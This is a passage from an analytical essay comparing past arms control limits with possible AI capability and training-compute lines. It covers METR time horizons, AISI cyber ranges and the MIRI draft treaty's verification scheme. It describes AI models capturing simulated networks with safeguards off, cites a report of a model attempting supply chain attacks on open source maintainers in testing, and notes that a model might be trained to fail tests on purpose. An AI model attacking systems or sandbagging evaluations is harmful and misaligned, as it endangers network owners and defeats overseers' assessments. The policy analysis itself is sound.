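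Even so, the ban has reduced what is at stake. Under the 150-kiloton cap, governments argued over explosions many times larger than the one at Hiroshima, whereas they now argue over explosions less than a thirtieth of its size. According to the review that Liang cites, tests below 100 tons can help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, but improving more advanced designs takes larger explosions.

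A small suspected breach can still undo the larger restraint. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and KRDO reports that DiNanno linked the decision to the alleged Chinese tests. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) quotes another American official saying the country was ready to carry out low-yield tests. If the major powers abandon the zero-yield limit, they have no obvious place to stop before they are back at 150 kilotons.

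### A whole class of missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent presence outside one missile factory in each country. A complete ban made their work easier, because any banned missile found after the deadline would have been a breach. But the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

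Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. American intelligence officials said Russia first fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired it less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a clear violation, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia insisted the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the United States raised the matter as early as 2013 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after getting no response.

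The category's boundary was therefore a number, and Russia claimed to be just on the permitted side of it. But the number did not necessarily cause the breach, since Russia had complained for years that the treaty denied it missiles that its neighbors, including China, were free to build.

### 1,550 warheads

New START, which took effect in 2011, is the strongest evidence that numerical limits can last. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries reduced their forces to meet these limits by the February 2018 deadline.

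Unlike SALT, New START limited the warheads themselves, and the two sides found a way to count them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that they exchanged lists showing how many warheads each missile carried. Each year, each side could make up to ten visits to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases, and up to eight to sites that held only missiles and launchers not in service. On arrival at a missile or submarine base, inspectors learned the declared number of warheads on every missile there and chose one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

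This procedure replaced one large count with a series of yes-or-no checks on whether a missile carried its declared number of warheads. Suppose a state at the limit has 500 deployed missiles and secretly adds one warhead to each of 155 of them, which takes it 10 percent over. If inspectors examine ten missiles a year at random, they have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one with an extra warhead. If the state adds a warhead to only ten missiles, the chance is about 18 percent. The inspections could catch substantial cheating quickly but would often miss a trivial excess.

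The warhead count was partly a convention. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. The two governments apparently cared more about having a rule they could both apply than about measuring destructive power exactly.

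New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending data, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Its last declaration, from September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the cap. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. The Deep Cuts Commission points out that countries can probably check the limits on missiles, launchers and bombers by satellite, but that the warhead limit is much harder to check without the treaty's data and inspections.

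Unlike the rivals in the earlier compute-cap example, neither side here abandoned restraint for fear that the other would see a breach. The State Department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American security. A few extra warheads make little difference when each side has about 1,500, and a large increase takes time. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States would need many months to load 400 to 500 more warheads onto its submarines. Neither side could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed and responded, so small doubts about the count were tolerable.

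New START expired on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. DiNanno complained that the treaty had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits "only as long as" the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes an American official who knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits.

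If both sides are still observing the limits, 1,550 has become a tacit focal point supported only by precedent. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing arms control and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. Because their arsenals are very unequal, the three countries would have to agree on shares, as the naval powers did in 1922. Some form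 of checking may come first. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States wants the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

### Landmines after the invasion of Ukraine

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids antipersonnel landmines altogether. It has no regular inspections, but members must report on their stockpiles and destroy them, and have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the ban looks absolute, but its exceptions are in the definition of a mine. For example, it does not cover mines built to destroy vehicles, or devices that a soldier sets off by remote control.

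Most members kept the ban for a quarter of a century. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving, and all five were out by February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and had watched Russia use mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine also announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not let a state leave while it is at war.

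None of these governments claimed that the rule was unclear, and the five that withdrew did so openly. They left because mines had become more valuable to them and because Russia, the country they feared, had never accepted the ban. Their restraint had not led Russia to show any, so they had little Russian restraint to lose by leaving.

### Does verification matter more than the form of the limit?

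The table sorts the agreements by form and by whether the parties could check them, either through inspections or by counting reliably from outside. Three treaties appear twice because their verification changed.

| | Checked | Unchecked or poorly checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | SALT launcher caps: largely kept, while warheads multiplied | Naval treaties: largely kept, with some evasion, until Japan left |
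| | Threshold Test Ban from 1990: no further disputes | Threshold Test Ban, 1974–1990: repeated accusations |
| | New START, 2011–2020: kept | New START, 2020–2026: roughly kept, with a possible small excess |
| **Category** | INF Treaty to 2001: kept | INF Treaty after 2001: Russia broke it |
| | Chemical Weapons Convention: kept by most members | Biological Weapons Convention: the Soviet Union broke it |
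| | | Ban on very small nuclear tests: repeated accusations |
| | | Mine Ban Treaty: kept by most members until several left |

Numerical limits and bans both did fairly well when the parties could check compliance, and had more trouble when they could not. The best evidence comes from three treaties in which the ability to check changed but the form of the limit stayed the same. Russia broke the INF Treaty after inspections ended. Doubts about New START's warhead limit grew after inspectors stopped visiting. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests ended once the two sides could measure each other's explosions.

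Besides verification, relations between Russia and the United States also changed. They were exceptionally good in 1990 and worsened after 2001. Friendly governments find it easier to admit inspectors and to keep their promises. Inspections do not always ensure compliance, either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Russia routinely violated the treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which set numerical limits on tanks and other heavy weapons and provided for inspections. But it also says the United States has never found Russia in breach of a numerical limit on nuclear weapons. The State Department later found a possible small excess, which qualifies that record only slightly.

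The form of a limit also affects how easily others can check it. Inspectors can show that a complete ban on a type of missile has been violated by finding just one, but to enforce a cap they need a trustworthy count of the whole force. A ban loses this advantage when the banned thing looks like something legal, as the Soviet germ weapons laboratories did.

Scharre and Lamberth reached a more favorable view of bans. They compared attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to recent treaties, and counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states actually did. They argue that success depends on how much states want restraint and whether it is feasible. Restraint is more feasible when the rule is clear, when states can comply and can see whether others do, and when only a few countries need to cooperate. They found that complete bans usually did better than rules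 that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. For instance, the London Naval Treaty required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, and the major navies abandoned that rule in the Second World War.

One explanation for the complicated Soviet-American treaties is that only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. This helps reconcile New START with Schelling's argument for limits based on differences in kind. His argument was mainly about enemies who cannot negotiate fully, whereas American and Russian negotiators could spend a year deciding how to count a warhead.

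### Do states ban only what they can do without?

Bans may last longer because governments ban weapons they hardly want. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans cover weapons of little military value. They also cite the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who separately studied past attempts at arms control and both considered a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important influence on the outcome.

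The raw record could be misleading, because bans could fail less often than numerical limits even if the form of a limit made no difference. Suppose that agreements of either kind fail 60 percent of the time for weapons that states value highly and 20 percent of the time for weapons they value little. If four-fifths of bans cover weapons of little value and four-fifths of numerical limits cover highly valued ones, 28 percent of bans will fail, compared with 52 percent of numerical limits.

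Submarines are an example of this selection effect. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on them might have succeeded where the rules on their use failed. Britain proposed such a ban at the Washington conference, but France and others valued submarines too much to accept it, so we can't observe how a ban on such a valued weapon would have fared.

The INF Treaty is some evidence that states can ban weapons they value, since both sides had recently spent heavily on the missiles they destroyed. But both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could hit many of the same targets. In the landmine withdrawals, by contrast, the weapon became more valuable while the rule stayed the same.

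In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe used a new data set on modern weapons technologies to study when states manage to limit them. They argue that agreement is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and it is also used in much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would then need to see so much to detect cheating that governments would fear exposing too many other secrets.

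Some numerical limits also ended sooner because they were written to expire. SALT I was to last five years and New START ten, with one possible extension of five. The INF Treaty and the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines set no end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 suggests that end dates matter. It limited each side to a fixed number of missile interceptors, eventually 100, though it also banned some kinds of defense outright. It had no end date and lasted 30 years, almost as long as the INF Treaty, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

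Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. None of the terms specified conditions that would show an agreement had achieved its purpose and could end. Most dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

Governments have reason to put end dates on numerical limits, since the right number depends on their rivals' arsenals and on what technology can do. But a limit with an end date survives only if both sides act to renew it, possibly when relations are poor. The United States could let New START lapse by not answering an offer, whereas Finland and Poland had to give formal notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, wait six months and defend the decision in public.

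## Does AI capability have natural breaks where a line could be drawn?

People who wanted to keep small nuclear weapons off the battlefield hoped to preserve a firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. AI capability might have a similar break if a new model could suddenly do far more than a slightly smaller or older one. Even if capability improved steadily, AI's effects could increase suddenly, just as a river that rises a centimeter an hour does little damage until it tops the levee. People can also agree to draw a line where nothing special happens, as they do with the voting age.

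Rival states need such an agreement whether or not AI capability has a natural gap, because a gap can't restrain a state that hasn't noticed it. A natural gap would only make the agreement easier to reach.

### Steady progress on average

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a measure of their prediction error falls smoothly, with no sudden drops, as training compute grows. Ten times as much compute lowered the error by about 11 percent in both small and large training runs. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

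A government cannot tell what a model can do from its prediction error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

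Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues (2025) at METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon of Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, though, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

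In November, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

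The pace has changed without an obvious break. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had historically doubled every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might produce a big jump that year, but saw none.

A time horizon would make a poor line between rivals because two governments could agree that AI was improving exponentially and still easily disagree about whether a particular model had passed 40 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely depends on how one estimates the human completion times. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than five months of progress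 at the 2025 pace. The choice of tasks matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data on its own staff's work.

### Were sudden abilities an illusion?

Some researchers thought that smooth averages hid jumps in particular skills. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. On multi-digit arithmetic, for instance, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

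Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must add numbers whose sum has ten digits, and it gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 70 percent of the time, it will answer about 3 percent of the problems correctly. At 90 percent per digit it will answer 35 percent correctly, and at 99 percent it will answer 90 percent correctly. A gradual improvement in accuracy per digit therefore produces a steep rise in the score. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

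The choice of scale can also distort comparisons of time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Scoring does not explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their prediction error falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Future methods might also bring larger jumps than past ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many of the most important improvements in method help more as training runs grow. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about 6 times as efficient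 as an older design in small experiments and 28 times as efficient with a hundred times more compute. If larger training runs make other such methods worthwhile, smooth progress so far is weak evidence that progress will stay smooth, but a government could not draw a line at a jump that nobody has found yet.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is also less reassuring outside the laboratory, where people often care only about the complete result. For example, a burglar gains nothing from a break-in that fails at the last step.

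### Breaking into a network

Cyberattacks show how steady gains in capability can produce a sudden change in effects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22. But Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

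The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-digit sums. An attacker with only one try at each of 32 steps would complete the attack about 3 percent of the time with a 90 percent success rate per step, and about 72 percent of the time with a 99 percent rate. Real models can retry, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of per-step reliability. Within a few weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts and, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

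The Last Ones had weak defenses, and AISI had planted a route into it. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, while its two successors had solved the network in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

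Other tests show a much smaller difference between the same models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) and on carrying out whole attacks (CyScenarioBench). The table compares the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (completed runs) | 0% | 100% |
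| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

METR found a similar pattern in tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that averages 50 percent on such tasks has therefore already gone from failure to reliable success on many of them, but not on many others.

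The technology may also have jumped somewhat. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new projection too. A British government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, calls the change brought by those two models a "step-change". But the models were also too capable for AISI's tests, as The Decoder notes, so it is hard to tell whether capability jumped or just began growing faster.

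For someone who owns a network like Zero Energy, the change in effects is real whichever it was. But the models had important help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network and responding to alarms, and a mistake in the router's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A bank with a security team on duty all night might still be safe from the same models.

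In hacking, the break comes at a different time for each target and moves when defenders install updates. No single level of hacking ability would strike every government as the point where things changed, whereas a nuclear explosion is recognizably different from other explosions wherever it happens.

Finding the break in advance is difficult too. AISI misjudged how soon models would beat Zero Energy, even though it designed Zero Energy itself. That matters because cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games depended on knowing roughly where the danger began.

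### From a scale to named levels

AI companies have tried to create breaks by dividing abilities into named levels. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and several companies have since published safety frameworks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe how these frameworks work in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, and describes one or more levels of it. If its tests show that a model has reached a level, the company must take certain measures, such as tightening security or pausing deployment.

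Most descriptions of AI capability are in words. Jackson and colleagues think that "meaningful uplift", for example, meaning real help to someone making a biological weapon, is too vague to enforce consistently. They also stress that an ability is only a source of risk, and that how much harm it does depends on who uses it and how well the targets can defend themselves.

OpenAI calls its highest cyber level "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. The rating is yes or no, but it depends on "many" and "hardened", which are matters of degree. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support a Critical rating for both Astra models. A stricter examiner could disagree, citing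 the lack of a security team or the elite challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed.

OpenAI responded to such doubts by assuming the more dangerous level. While still developing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and expanded its tests of the model's safeguards. Companies had already taken this approach with less dangerous levels. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later.

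A company can take this approach because the measures mostly burden the company itself, but it would be dangerous for rival states. If each government retaliated whenever it could not rule out that the other had crossed a line, both would soon act like the nervous rivals described earlier, who treat smaller and smaller training runs as breaches.

OpenAI has released models that reached its Critical level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first, and OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched that model in November. Reaching the level triggers precautions, but OpenAI writes the definition, runs many of the tests and decides what follows. The level could still be useful to governments as a proposal that everyone in the field has heard of, like the hill that Schelling's airplane passenger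 happened to mention.

Governments may also have to give up more than they expect to stay below such a level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer can therefore cross a limit on hacking ability without trying to, and a state that promised to stay below one might have to slow its whole AI industry.

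### Can an arbitrary line hold?

Many lines work without any natural break. Most democracies let people vote from age 18, although people don't suddenly become wiser on that birthday. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, so an arbitrary voting age gained support from a draft age already in use. A California law, SB 53, also sets thresholds where there is no natural break. It applies to AI risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues note.

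These lines have advantages that a line between rivals would lack. Birth certificates settle a voter's age, and a single government enforces the rule.

The limit of a country's territorial waters is a closer parallel. Many states long claimed a belt three nautical miles wide, a distance traditionally linked to the range of a cannon. Claims later diverged, with some reaching 200 miles, and UN conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on a width. The convention that governments adopted in 1982 allows 12 miles. The United States never joined it but has claimed 12 miles since 1988, the same width the Soviet Union claimed. Nothing in the sea changes at 12 miles, but the number could hold because many states had already adopted it and any navy can measure it. In return, the great naval powers also got a right of passage through straits that the wider belts would otherwise have closed.

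An AI capability line would need a measurement that both sides trusted as much as a ship's position. A pass-or-fail test might provide one, but a time horizon would not. Suppose two governments agreed that a model crosses the line if it captures a particular simulated network at least once in ten runs. A model that never succeeds would pass every inspection. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of runs, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, inspectors would catch it 97 percent of the time. They would always catch one like GPT-6 Astra. Only models with a small chance of success would cause disputes. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of runs, two teams of inspectors would each catch it 40 percent of the time and would often disagree. Few models would fall in that range if they tend to go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a generation.

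The governments would still have to set how much computation the inspectors could let a model use on each run, since AISI found that models kept improving as it let them use more. A developer might train a model to fail the test on purpose. Both sides would also have to keep the test from developers who could use it for practice, while showing each other enough of it to trust the result.

The United States and China would also have to choose a test that suits them both. OpenAI's models have already captured Zero Energy, so a line there would require the United States to withdraw models that its companies are selling. A line just above the best American models would look to China like an attempt to preserve an American lead. The experiments on focal points suggest that people coordinate badly when each side prefers a different answer.

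That lead may be short. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's cyber tasks about four months after Opus 4.6 came out. At the start of 2025, such models were six to ten months behind. A shorter lead makes a common line less unequal, but also gives governments less time to agree on one before both sides pass it.

Negotiators would probably do best to pick a test that every model still fails, because neither side would then have to give up anything it already had. FrontierCyber's elite challenges may be such a test. But models could pass it before the two sides agree on it. Models went from first capturing The Last Ones to reliably capturing Zero Energy in less than eight months, while negotiators took more than twenty years to agree on a 12-mile limit for territorial seas.

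## Can a fixed amount of training compute serve as a line between rival states?

The main attraction of a cap on training compute is that a developer can work out how much compute a training run will take before starting it, but can't be sure what the model will be able to do until it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead worldwide enforcement of such a cap. They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but settled on compute because it can be predicted before training.

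### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The computation is counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.

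An inspector can estimate total training compute from the hardware without knowing anything about the model. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same chips because they assume 50 percent use and a shorter number format that doubles the speed. Two honest analysts could therefore disagree by a factor of 2.5 about the same machines, so a treaty has to specify the counting method as well as the limit.

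Regulators had good reasons to choose compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that AI systems had gained abilities fairly predictably as developers used more compute. A threshold let regulators target only a handful of the most capable models. The hardware is also easier to trace than software, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

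### Numbers that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted the same threshold in SB 53. South Korean officials considered the American figure when they chose the same one for their own law, which took effect in January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

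In June, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) presented a bipartisan draft of a federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft too defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

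| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other conditions | Manage risks, protect users |
| US federal draft | 10²⁶, with revenue above $50 million | Publish reports on new models, report critical incidents |

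The evidence for China is thinner. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the committee's September 2025 framework as introducing principles for grading risks, which do not amount to a prohibition.

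The number 10²⁶ seems to have spread as a focal point, because governments copied a number that others had already noticed. But none of these rules forbids developers from crossing it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the operator of a system above the threshold may have to plan for the system's risks and protect users throughout its life. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that compute is one of several conditions that must all be met. The Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that few models meet them.

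A compute threshold that triggers duties is much easier to agree on than one that forbids training. A counting error near 10²⁶ operations might lead a California company to file an unnecessary report, while the same error under a treaty could lead one government to accuse another of cheating. Each regulator also enforces its own rule and can revise the number on its own. The American draft calls for yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions, and Congress would not need China's consent to follow them.

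GCSP describes a proposal to use a training compute band between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, together with demonstrated abilities, as an international reference. Such a band could help governments choose which models to test, but if it were used as a prohibition, they would argue over where in that tenfold range the limit lay. A ban at 10²⁶ would also affect products already on the market. Ord estimates that xAI used about that much compute on just the later stages of training Grok 4.

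### A treaty that forbids

The MIRI draft sets much lower limits, and it does prohibit training above them.

| Operations in the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by inspectors and only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, when modifying an existing model | Prohibited |

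For a run in the middle range, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, although according to the commentary on the same article, such runs need only a report. A technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars or medical systems.

The draft treaty's prohibition starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 needed. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above that threshold, and people could keep using them under the treaty. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments could not safely wait to see whether a system met that definition, so the draft uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that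 anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Parties would also have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and open the sites to monitoring. Any group small enough to go unregistered would be too slow to make a prohibited run practical. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

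After finding a large site, inspectors would still have to check how its chips were used. At 40 percent use, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to account for at least 99 percent of the chips' time each month to rule out a single prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this might work. The operator would record what its chips did, inspectors would rerun some of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trusted, and the operator would then show that too little unexplained time remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart judged this difficult and thought that most of the technical methods needed years of development, though physical access to the sites could often replace them.

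If a government or company broke the rules, the other parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers. Threats of sabotage would then be tied to a breach of the rules, which is a more definite trigger than "a bid for dominance". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Supporters of numerical caps argue that they avoid disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. That limit is an awkward precedent, since its clear wording did not prevent years of accusations. A cap on training compute has a further problem, because the same number of operations produces more capable models every year.

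### What does a fixed cap permit after two years?

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years after a cap is set, a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have taken 9 to 3,600 times as much compute at the start. The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ and adds a middle case, the best guess of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

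| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap is worth after two years, at the original efficiency | Cap that would hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

In the middle case, the cap would have to fall to 10²² within two years. The MIRI draft does not require reports of runs below that level, and sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about 18 days. If the yearly factor were 3, the same decline would take a little over four years.

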